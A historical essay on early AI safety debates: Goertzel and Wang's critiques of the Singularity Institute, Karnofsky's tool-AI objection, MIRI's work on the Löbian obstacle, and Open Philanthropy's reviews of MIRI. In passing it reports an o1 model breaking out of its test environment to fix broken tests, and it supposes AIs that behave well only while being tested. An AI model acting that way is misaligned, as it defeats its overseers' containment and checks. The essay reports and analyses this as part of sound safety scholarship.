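Muehlhauser largely conceded the point. He said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write one for "whatever I end up believing" once he had worked through the reasoning. The paper he had just written with Salamon made only the milder claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value", which Goertzel thought almost obvious. Muehlhauser made a similar admission that year about some of the complaints in Karnofsky's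 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

Goertzel suspected that the Institute had not written its argument down because the argument was full of holes. The Institute may also have been too small and disorganised to write it, so the lack of a written argument is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. But outsiders had good reason to discount the Institute's confidence when they couldn't examine the argument behind it.

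The two men did argue in detail about one premise, that a superintelligence would keep its original goal. Muehlhauser asked Goertzel to imagine one whose goal was to reshape every molecule into Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it would keep that goal, for the reason Bostrom had given in the case of paperclips. Goertzel replied that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real AGI would have to run partly on other, less deliberate processes, and would probably drift away from such a stupid goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but added that the Institute had none for its side either. His theory also raises a problem for his own project, because an AGI that can drift away from Mickey Mouse might also drift away from kindness, unless something steers intelligent minds towards good goals. Goertzel believed that something did, but he held this belief only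 as an intuition about harmony with the cosmos.

### Pei Wang on education

Pei Wang, who was building AGI at Temple University, rejected early safety theory more firmly than Goertzel did. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. He argued that an adaptive system forms new goals from its experience, so the goals its designers gave it won't necessarily keep controlling its behavior. Its morals will therefore depend mainly on how people educate it, and designers can't guarantee a safe AI any more than parents can ensure at birth that a child will never become a criminal. He concluded that people who don't know how to build AGI can't know how to make it safe, because working out how to educate a system requires understanding how it works.

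Muehlhauser answered that an AGI would change its methods as it learned but would have a reason to protect its final goals. He also said that researchers could work on most of the open problems on his list before anyone built AGI. For example, they could already study what humans want, which they would need to know for almost any design. This is a good reply to the claim that no useful work was possible, but it doesn't answer another of Wang's points, that a system with perfectly good goals can still do harm through ignorance in a new situation.

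They also disagreed about whether AGI research should slow down. Wang thought that only more research on all the related topics would make AGI safer, and that nobody had enough evidence to ask others to slow their work. Muehlhauser asked whether the same reasoning would justify making bird flu deadlier to humans. A reader of the dialogue argued that Wang's position gives people a reason not to fund safety research but no reason to fund AGI. The reader added that building an AGI sounds like a bad idea if it is like raising a child, but with much more uncertainty about the outcome. Someone else objected that most children grow up to be fairly ordinary adults, and was then asked how dangerous an ordinary adult would be with superhuman power.

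### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel set out a fuller alternative to the Institute's programme with Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave up on any guarantee and looked for ways to make a good outcome more likely:

1. Build AGIs that can learn all the kinds of ethical knowledge people use, including habit and empathy as well as rules.
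2. Teach them ethics through experience, in a way that suits their stage of development.
3. Give them stable goal systems with a few top goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, and involve people closely.
5. Connect AGIs to the "Global Brain", meaning the whole network of people, computers and the internet.
6. Help people with opposing values reach a consensus that can guide an AGI's goals.
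7. Create a community of AGIs that can correct each other.
8. Develop AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
9. Build advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

Some of this is closer to the Institute's thinking than the quarrel suggests. Goertzel and Pitt's advice to give AGIs clear top goals resembles Bostrom's. They gave it because humans, who lack such goals, often behave badly when they have too much power. They also admitted that a community of AGIs offers no protection if one of them has a hard takeoff and changes its ethics in the process.

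The advice to hurry assumes that computers and programming tools will keep improving. The same ideas would produce AGI more slowly in 2012 than in 2022, so an early start would give ethical theory more time to keep up. In 2001, Yudkowsky had used better hardware as a reason for haste. The argument for an early start works only if early progress doesn't speed up later progress much. An impressive early system could attract money and talent, bringing everyone to the dangerous stage sooner. Goertzel and Pitt expected exciting results to bring more money for AGI, but hoped more money for AGI ethics would follow.

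A more basic problem is that the AGI Nanny would need at least human-level intelligence and enough power to police the world, and would have to give up that power when humanity was ready. Goertzel thought it would be easier to make safe because it wouldn't redesign itself, but its builders would still have to trust it with control over everyone before they had the mature theory of AGI ethics it was supposed to allow time for.

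### What happened to the experimental approach

Most AI safety research in 2026 consists of experiments on existing models, much as Goertzel expected. Researchers test models for deception, retrain them and check the results, and look inside them to see how they reach their answers. Training with examples and feedback is also closer to Wang's idea of education than to a proof about a goal system. These models did not come from OpenCog, and they learned mostly from enormous amounts of text instead of growing up like children. Still, Goertzel and Wang were right that studying real systems would reveal a great deal that researchers couldn't have worked out in advance.

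This is good evidence that much of the early theory was premature, but weaker evidence about the danger. Years of testing without a hard takeoff count against the fear that an early experiment would be the last one, but a system too weak to take over would pass that test even if its more capable successors were dangerous. Experiments can also reveal a fault without showing anyone how to fix it. And an AI that could recognise a test might behave well only until the test was over, so the method could become less reliable as systems became more dangerous. AI companies now use a version of Goertzel's argument to justify building the systems they want to study.

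Goertzel's plan also requires that people be able to stop if the experiments go badly. He listed a pause as an option, but wrote in the same post that humanity was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. He and Pitt later rejected bans for much the same reason as Vinge, and added that nobody could monitor AGI development effectively. If they were right, somebody would build the next system even if researchers discovered that it was too dangerous.

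## GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Institute, 2011–2012

Donors kept asking GiveWell whether they should give money to the Institute. In a June blog post, GiveWell (2010) wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. Holden Karnofsky then spent two years looking into the question. He interviewed the Institute's staff, read most of Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts, and debated one of the Institute's supporters at length.

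In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell shouldn't recommend the Institute. His colleagues agreed with that conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. The people who commented on a draft included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Muehlhauser, who headed the Institute at the time.

### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky had tried out most of his arguments a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a transcript of their phone call in May of that year, along with six weeks of emails.

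Karnofsky asked what the Institute had produced that would help make AI safe. Tallinn said its main contribution so far was pointing out the problem. He hoped it would later build tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought this was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn replied that he put the chance of everyone dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, so he felt like a patient with a terminal disease, for whom looking for a cure was better than doing nothing, even if it might be a bad time to look.

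Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who was on the call, doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough to make that comparison. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected, and trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky added that a bomb squad might already be on its way. In terms of the formula for lives saved, Amodei feared that H, the harm the work does, could be large, and Karnofsky feared that S, the share of the work's effect that nobody else would bring about, could be close to zero.

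Karnofsky's reason was that AI would help with the research. If some knowledge becomes useful only when people can build AGI, he argued, then by that time a less general AI will probably be able to produce it far more efficiently. He imagined a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, at a superhuman level, and would quickly surpass everything the Institute had written. Tallinn accepted that this could happen but thought Karnofsky couldn't assume it. They hardly disagreed about when AGI might arrive. Tallinn gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky said this didn't sound unreasonable, but he expected many revolutionary kinds of narrow AI to come first.

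This argument against early theory is serious, but it depends on timing. Theory from 2011 makes almost no difference if the helpful AI arrives years before the dangerous one, but a head start could matter a great deal if the gap is only a few months. People may also need some theory of their own to tell whether the AI's answers are right.

### Launching a design that nobody has tested

In the first of his three main objections, Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had built an AGI and written a formal argument that the AGI's goal was Friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument and found no mistake. Even then, he saw a more than 90% chance of an outcome about as bad as an Unfriendly AI would bring.

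Holden Karnofsky listed several ways an AI designed to be safe could still be dangerous. The formal definition of safety might fail to capture the programmers' values, or it might capture them exactly and those values might prove catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. The goal might be fine but the AI's picture of the world wrong, and this might not show until the AI had already changed its surroundings a great deal. He expected there were other ways he hadn't thought of. He argued that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them as they go, and the Institute itself said that a small error would probably be fatal. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with failed security proofs in cryptography.

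Muehlhauser's answer, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (July 2012), agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added difficulties Karnofsky had left out. For example, an AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic ideas about what the world is made of, or the idea of a Friendly AI might be incoherent. But Muehlhauser thought that anyone who didn't try to build a Friendly AI would almost certainly get an unfriendly one. In his view, Karnofsky had shown only that the theory could lower the risk by a limited amount, which the Institute had never denied.

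Who is right depends on the alternative to a Friendly AGI. If a careless AGI is certain to kill everyone and a Friendly one has a 90% chance of doing so, the theory prevents a tenth of all such disasters, and few charities could do as much good. But if some other approach carries a risk of 30%, then persuading its developers to build a Friendly AGI instead triples the danger. Karnofsky believed he knew of a safer approach, and said later that even if he was wrong about it, people might find others.

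In a separate reply in June 2012, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could be 90% sure that a hundred careful experts would miss something. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so, and said he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if humanity had two hundred years to work on the problem and "no penalty for guessing wrong". He also denied that the Institute expected a proof to guarantee safety. Proving that an AI's goals stay stable as it rewrites itself gives the AI a chance of working, he said, and most of the safety has to come from choosing the right thing to prove.

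The remark about two hundred years is a large concession to Karnofsky, because the chance to guess wrong without penalty is the feedback he said was missing.

Nobody has since launched an AGI relying on a proof, so the 90% figure remains untested. MIRI has become at least as pessimistic as Karnofsky was, since it now calls for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. AI companies have adopted the method his side favored. They release a model, see what goes wrong, and try to correct it in the next one. But people can learn only from mistakes they notice and survive, and the Institute originally worried about mistakes they would not notice or would not survive.

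### Tools and agents

The safer approach that Karnofsky had in mind was tool AI, and his second objection was that the Institute had ignored it. He explained the difference between a tool and an agent with a program that has two steps:

1. Using the data it has, the program calculates which action would score highest on some measure.
2. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

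His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the user the best one. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that it could further by tricking anyone into taking a particular road.

Karnofsky and Tallinn's emails contain a sketch of an AGI built along the same lines. The AGI uses the user's request to work out what would count as a good result. It then predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, scores the outcomes, and reports the best action. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step needed abilities that people and computers didn't already have. He expected programmers to build the prediction step by discovering how human brains make predictions and running the same method on better hardware.

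The Institute had written about AIs that only answer questions, which it called oracles. But it usually pictured an oracle as a confined agent with its own goals, whereas a tool, as Karnofsky described it, has no goals to contain.

If such a tool is possible, the value of the Institute's work changes greatly. People could ask a tool AGI to help them design a Friendly agent, and its help might make all earlier Friendliness theory pointless. They could examine its reasoning without fearing that it meant to mislead them. They could also ask it what an agent with a particular goal would do before anybody built one. Karnofsky thought people should picture AGI this way by default, because nearly all software already worked as a tool or could easily do so. The Institute was encouraging people to build agents instead. He therefore concluded that the Institute's work would most likely not affect the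 risk of extinction, but that if it did, it would raise the risk.

He had heard three answers from the Institute's supporters:

- **An AGI will have to improve itself, and this will make it an agent.** Karnofsky thought people could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool.
- **It will have to act in order to collect data.** He replied that it could recommend what data to collect and leave the decision to people, who could drop some of the checks once it had proved reliable in a given area.
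- **Somebody will build an agent to gain power before others do.** He agreed that this was possible, but thought that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory as well. The remedy was security to stop such people.

Tallinn had raised a simpler objection, that a tool is very easy to turn into an agent. A short "master program" can query the tool for the best action, carry it out, and repeat. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work. He was more worried about a greedy or malicious person using the tool to take over the world, and he didn't see how research on Friendliness would prevent that.

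Tallinn then argued that Karnofsky's position required three claims to be true: the first AGI would be a tool, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to make another kind of AGI. He put the chance that all three were true at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. To be 99% sure that three independent claims are all true, a person has to be about 99.7% sure of each. Karnofsky said that this wasn't exactly his position. He thought it most likely that people working with narrow AI would overtake the Institute's research before anyone built an AGI of any kind, which doesn't require all three claims. But his argument that tools would keep people safe does require something close to those claims.

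### Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI

Yudkowsky argued that a tool sounds safe only while people describe it in English. A programmer has to turn "show the user a plan" into mathematics, and each step contains a problem that is easy to miss.

The reporting step is a good example. A complete explanation of why Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommended a move would be a tree of billions of positions. If a tool AGI proposed a DNA sequence that would cure cancer, people might be unable to check the claim. Its makers could require it to give explanations that people understand and believe, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on people. A reader had suggested an example of what could go wrong, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes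 the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool takes nearly the same skills as building a safe agent. He argued that someone has to work out from a design's mathematics what it would do, and that society should have full-time specialists in this, as it has for pricing financial options. The Institute existed to employ them. He also thought it unfair to accuse the Institute of neglecting the tool approach, since Good, Kurzweil, Goertzel and many others had each proposed a solution to the dangers of AI and none had proposed this one. He also rejected the idea that software naturally asks for permission. A car doesn't ask the driver before it corrects a skid, and trading programs buy and sell shares too fast for anyone to approve each order.

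The point about neglect is fair, but it doesn't affect whether tools are safer. The point about specialists is harder to assess because it changes what donors would be paying for. Karnofsky had criticised a theory, and the Institute was now asking donors to support experts who would work on whatever approach turned out best. He answered that the broader an organisation's mission is, the more evidence donors need that its people are exceptionally able. Donors can at least judge a narrow project by whether it meets its targets.

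The two men then tried to settle the matter with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Karnofsky suggested keeping AIXI's predictions and removing its power to act on them. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI would predict only its own future inputs, such as the next signal from a camera. It would combine a huge number of programs whose inner workings need not match anything people have words for, so its makers wouldn't know how to ask it about human happiness, for example. Karnofsky thought programmers had often solved this sort of problem by designing a good display, as with Google Maps, which people can use even though it doesn't represent roads the way they do.

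On transparency, later AI looks more like Yudkowsky's description. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to be transparent because its programmers had written each step. Nobody wrote the steps inside the leading models, which are neural networks that store what they have learned in billions of numbers. Researchers can now read some of it, but only after years of developing methods, and a model's own account of its reasoning is not always accurate.

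### How tools became agents

*Tools want to become agents*, a post from July 2014, describes how a tool AI could become an agent without aiming to. Suppose a user asks it for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else they own. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge, in which case a tool that works correctly will recommend it.

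In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern made a broader argument from competition, that an AI that can only calculate will be less efficient and less valuable than one that acts, because it has to wait for people. If a person spends a minute approving each step of a thousand-step task, the approvals alone take nearly 17 hours. An agent that takes a second per step finishes in about 17 minutes. Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent, because an agent can try something, see what happens, and decide what to look at next, while a tool can only use the data people give it. If this is right, anyone who insists on tools will fall behind people who don't. Muehlhauser had also warned that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world.

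*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further and denies that engineers can simply choose to make a tool. Training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and behave more like agents. AI companies also want agents, because their customers do.

For several years, events seemed to support Karnofsky. Early large language models learned to predict the text in a fixed collection, and did nothing until somebody typed a request. This was much closer to his sketch than to an AI that pursued a single goal by every means available. In 2023 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, looking back at the debate, was still surprised that such capable systems behaved so little like agents. But programmers had long been trying to change that. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI starting to sell access to a language model,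 somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

By 2026, AI agents had become a standard product. They write and run software for hours at a time, often in large teams. The program around the model is very similar to the one Tallinn described. It prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, returns the result and repeats. Companies also train their models specifically for long tasks.

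Karnofsky was right that a very capable AI could be a tool, and the Institute should have discussed the possibility sooner. But he was wrong to tell Tallinn that people wouldn't connect such a system to anything that acts "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". Companies have connected theirs while admitting that their safety methods are imperfect. He also expected anyone who rushed to build agents to have no interest in safety research, but the companies that sell agents employ many of the people who do that research.

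He also misjudged how programmers would build the systems. In 2011 he pointed out that people had written the best chess programs, which had not taught themselves from the rules alone. Six years later DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess that way and beat one of the strongest existing programs. Tallinn had thought it easier to start a learning process and watch it run than to work out how intelligence operates. Tallinn was closer to the truth on this, although developers still direct most of the process.

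### A chain of unlikely steps

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on many more assumptions than it seemed to. Friendliness theory matters most if AI jumps suddenly from narrow skills to general superintelligence. He thought it more likely that narrow AI would keep improving in one field after another, until the world had changed so much that a theory from 2012 would be useless.

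He also doubted that programmers could separate intelligence from Friendliness. The makers of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, seemed to judge its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Apple could judge its assistant Siri only by whether it helped people. If "intelligent" in practice means "does what the programmers think is good", then a project that makes its AI intelligent will also make it fairly Friendly. Karnofsky put the chance at over 90% that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

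Karnofsky also had lesser doubts. AGI might be far off, or less powerful than the Institute believed, or it might prefer to bargain with people. Humans are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but haven't managed it, and he could imagine people preferring an honest deal with mosquitoes if one were possible. But he wrote that he would have found the Institute's case strong if these had been his only objections.

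Muehlhauser answered with an argument that doesn't depend on abrupt progress. He said machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them easily, but they won't necessarily do what people want. Some research can make it more likely that they will, and people should start now because hardly anyone is doing it and it may take a long time. He added that progress could be abrupt even if no AI improved itself. If the hardware is ready long before anyone works out the software, the first successful program could become 10 billion copies as fast as computers can copy it.

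This argument is better than the one Karnofsky attacked and has fewer steps. But it supports AI safety research in general, so a donor who accepts every step might still prefer to fund someone other than the Institute.

Events have supported Karnofsky on the jump, which hasn't come, and partly on the link between intelligence and Friendliness. A model trained only to predict text is awkward to use, because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Companies turn it into a good assistant by training it on people's judgements of which answers are helpful. This training makes the model both more useful and more likely to do what people want, so it builds some Friendliness into the product.

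It doesn't guarantee that the model will do only what people intend. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that was skilled enough to break out of its test environment to fix broken tests, even though the environment was meant to contain it.

An agent could correctly say that an action, such as attacking a stranger's software, would be harmful, and then take that action anyway. Watson could never have done this because it only answered questions, and a system that only answers questions looks good whenever its answers are good. Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2002 when he saw this possibility, that an AI could understand what people value without being motivated by it.

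Karnofsky was probably right that most of the Institute's early theory would become irrelevant, but wrong about its distinction between capability and Friendliness. AI companies no longer use the word "Friendly", but they put a good deal of effort into checking whether a capable model will also do what they intend.

### The organisation and its donors

In the rest of his post, Karnofsky questioned whether the Institute was the right group for the task even if its arguments were sound. He thought that such important claims, if argued well, should have won more impressive supporters. People had named Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil to him as famous supporters, but both seemed to disagree with the Institute when he heard them speak. The Institute's plans contained few measurable goals beyond such things as a new website and more papers. Its staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually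 rational without having the achievements to show for it, and they spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of AI. Someone had also stolen $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Karnofsky had urged the Institute to test itself by inventing something that people would pay for, such as better speech recognition. He reasoned that if it understood intelligence better than others did, it should be able to do this along the way. Tallinn objected that nobody asks a cure for a deadly disease to be useful for something else. This is true of a cure that works, but patients can see whether they have recovered, and the Institute's donors had no comparable way to judge its work.

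Muehlhauser conceded most of the criticisms of the organisation. He said that the Institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. When he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. After he took charge that November, he phoned the Institute's advisers, and most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. By the time of Karnofsky's post, the Institute had a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly reports and several people monitoring its bank accounts. A colleague said that these improvements couldn't have happened without more money. Muehlhauser replied that most of them cost very little and came from a beginner's guide to running a charity.

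He defended the time the Institute spent on blogs and conferences. He argued that a research team needed at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the Institute had to build an audience before it could find either.

Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the Institute for the time being. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a "relatively high-potential cause" and planned to investigate it further, but he didn't think the Institute was entitled to donations because it was almost the only group in its field. Donors could instead put their money in a fund and wait for something better. He thought withholding the money would probably do more for the Institute's own mission than giving it, because the Institute would have a reason to improve.

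Karnofsky's low probabilities would not have been enough to support this advice. If there were a 10% chance that Friendliness theory mattered and a 10% chance that a Friendly AGI then turned out well, the combined chance would be 1%. On Salamon's 2009 figures, AI threatened 490 million expected deaths, so preventing 1% of them would save 4.9 million lives. A $100 million project would then save a life for about $20. Even at a hundred times that cost, it would be a better buy than bednets at $4,000 a life. To refuse, Karnofsky needed either his claim that the work might do harm or his older argument, from the debate about Pascal's mugging, that donors shouldn't take such calculations literally. He later changed his mind about much of this, and GiveWell's offshoot Open Philanthropy became one of the field's largest funders.

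## MIRI's mathematical research programme and its abandonment, 2010–2025

Karnofsky thought that a theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would probably be useless by the time anyone could build AGI. But in 2013, the Singularity Institute became MIRI and turned to mathematics about how an ideal agent should reason and modify itself, hoping that the results would still matter decades later. This work became known as agent foundations.

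### Reasons to start decades early

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that it would be easier to learn how to reduce the risk as advanced AI came closer. For the time being they recommended work "whose benefits will compound over time". They suggested four kinds:

- theory of AIs that rewrite themselves and keep their goals
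- computer emulations of the brains of particular people with known motives
- models of how AI might develop and what could go wrong
- better institutions, including better forecasting and ways to avoid an arms race

The Institute was too small to do all this, so it hoped to get each programme started and let others take it up.

Mathematics suits this plan because theorems stay true and later researchers can build on them, but Goertzel's doubt about early theory also applies to that later work.

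The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) listed solving open problems in Friendly AI theory as the first of its core strategies. Staff would look for researchers at universities, mathematics olympiads and programming contests. But three of the plan's four priorities for the next year were outreach, better management and the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky also had to finish his books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI.

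In October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky explained why MIRI had turned to mathematics to Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem and he didn't expect it to start, so MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would, but most of his reasons were indirect. He said technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy papers did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too. He also said universities took technical work more seriously, and he expected to learn some things about the risk only by trying to build a safe system.

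Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in July 2014, asked when each kind of work does the most good. People see distant problems badly, so a researcher who starts decades ahead may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought specific research might easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. Other work gains from an early start:

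- Changing direction is more useful before a movement has gone far the wrong way.
- People who acquire skills or improve an organisation early can benefit for longer.
- An hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work by others.

Ord thought early work of this kind might be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. He therefore wanted more of it over the next decade, and more of the research on particular risks after that. He made some allowance for "serial depth", meaning that some research has to happen in stages that each depend on the one before. If every result depends on the last, a hundred mathematicians can't do in one year what would take one mathematician a hundred years. But he was unsure how many years of head start this justified.

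All of this assumed, based on a survey of AI experts, that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) put more weight on the uncertainty about dates and concluded that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. One of Ord's readers made the related point that a researcher contributes a larger share of the total if AI arrives before most of the safety work has happened.

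Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 20% chance that AI comes early, when safety researchers have done only 100 years of work between them, and an 80% chance that it comes late, after 10,000 years of work. Suppose also that the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the amount others have already done. A year of work done early is then worth 0.2/100, or 0.002, even if it is no use when AI comes late. A year done late is worth 0.8/10,000, or 0.00008. If better information makes the late year ten times as useful, as Ord suggested, it is worth 0.0008, which is still less than the early year, even though AI is more likely to come late.

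Ord also made exceptions for early research that attracts researchers, money or academic respect, or that shows people which problems to work on. These were largely Muehlhauser's reasons. If this reasoning was right, MIRI's mathematics could be worth funding even if no AI ever used it, as long as it brought good people into the field.

### How an AI could trust its successor

The best-known problem in agent foundations concerns an AI that wants to replace itself with a better version. Suppose the AI acts only after it has proved that an action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. It is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same policy and also uses T. It can't check everything the successor will ever do, so it tries a general argument:

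1. The successor will act only when it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Anything that T proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The AI can't prove the second step of this seemingly harmless argument. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any statement P, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can prove P itself. An AI that could prove the second step for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that 0 = 1 and that a lethal action is safe.

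Löb's proof is short, though it takes some getting used to:

1. Write a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P". Logicians have a standard method for making a sentence refer to itself like this.
2. Suppose T proves L. T can then also prove that it has proved L, and putting this together with L gives a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning too, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
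3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves P, then P". The two together give "if T proves L, then P", which is L.
4. So T has now proved L, and can prove that it has. From L it then gets P.

An AI can still trust a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own. Suppose T1 is T plus an axiom saying that whatever T proves is true. An AI that uses T1 can then approve a successor that uses T. Repeating the step gives T2, T3 and so on. But an AI that starts with T100 can approve only a successor that uses T99 or something weaker, and after a hundred replacements the AI is back to plain T. Losing some reasoning power at every change makes such an AI poorly suited to repeated self-improvement. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had written in 2010 that a self-improving AI might need to make a million consecutive changes to its code without a single catastrophe.

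In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, which makes it hard for an agent to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons the way it does. MIRI studied the problem even though it did not expect a real AI to prove a theorem before every action. It thought that researchers who couldn't say how an agent should trust its successor, even given perfect logic and unlimited computing power, didn't yet understand the problem and were unlikely to solve it by accident in a messier system.

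In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky also explained why he didn't want to rely on testing. If you draw 1,000 balls from a barrel and none is bad, you can be fairly sure the next one is good, but only if it comes from the same barrel. An AI that has become superintelligent faces a situation that nobody could test beforehand, and each change it makes to itself could permanently distort its purpose. He doubted that testing could raise the chance of success even to 90%.

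Steinhardt replied that there was a range of options between proofs and blind trust. The human brain, for instance, has no small part that makes a decision alone, which protects it from one bad suggestion. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would accept a vision system that had learned from data and that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was fairly happy to put one inside a Friendly AI, but he was much more worried about a learned system that decided how to change itself.

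Today's leading models are much closer to what worried him. A single trained network both interprets the input and chooses what to do, so there is no separate part that decides on changes and that mathematicians could make rigorous. This makes MIRI's theory harder to apply, but the question of whether a system's goals survive when it changes remains. In *TsviBT's Shortform* (2024), TsviBT complained that the alignment field had mistaken this question for one about guarantees or ideal rationality. TsviBT argued that a highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge, and that this involves deep changes to the mind, with strong goal-driven forces acting on every part of it.

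MIRI made some progress. After a workshop in November 2012, Paul Christiano, who later advised Open Philanthropy, developed a way to replace proofs with probabilities, which avoids part of the obstacle. In 2016 MIRI's researchers found a method called logical induction, which assigns sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi, and improves them over time. A reasoner using it can also come to trust its own future judgements. The method needs far too much computing power to be practical.

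### Open Philanthropy's reviews and grants

Joshua Fox argued in 2013, much as Legg had in 2008, that a team with a provably safe design would lose the race to a team without one. MIRI largely agreed that the safety-focused team would start at a disadvantage. Muehlhauser said in the October conversation that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI, and that anyone who thought about safety from the beginning would build something very different.

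In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether the theory was any good. MIRI sent it five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned what MIRI called logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction addresses, and the other concerned systems that reason about computations like their own. Open Philanthropy had the work assessed in several ways:

- Two of its four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah) reviewed each of the first four papers in detail.
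- Seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed them as outsiders.
- Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, reviewed the unpublished result on logical induction after a presentation.
- Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered, and talked to MIRI's staff many times.

The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its reviewer. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative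 AI within 20 years; ten years later, every leading AI system uses deep learning.

MIRI's research looks expensive compared with a graduate student's work. MIRI was spending a little under $2 million a year, or roughly $2.6 million in 18 months. Its own training-camp group had put the cost of a graduate student at $100,000 a year, so one to three years of work would cost $100,000 to $300,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair to MIRI, because its budget also paid for other things and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff.

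MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more time for discussion. If that was true, their verdict was weak evidence about its progress. But donors would then also have hardly any way to tell good work from bad, which was one of Karnofsky's complaints in 2012.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. Its staff thought their own judgement might be wrong, since few people were qualified to assess the work, and they wanted more people with unusual approaches in the field. They also credited MIRI with indirect benefits of the kind Muehlhauser had hoped for, because it had explained the alignment problem early and inspired other researchers. But they thought MIRI's undiplomatic way of talking had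 often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid to be associated with it.

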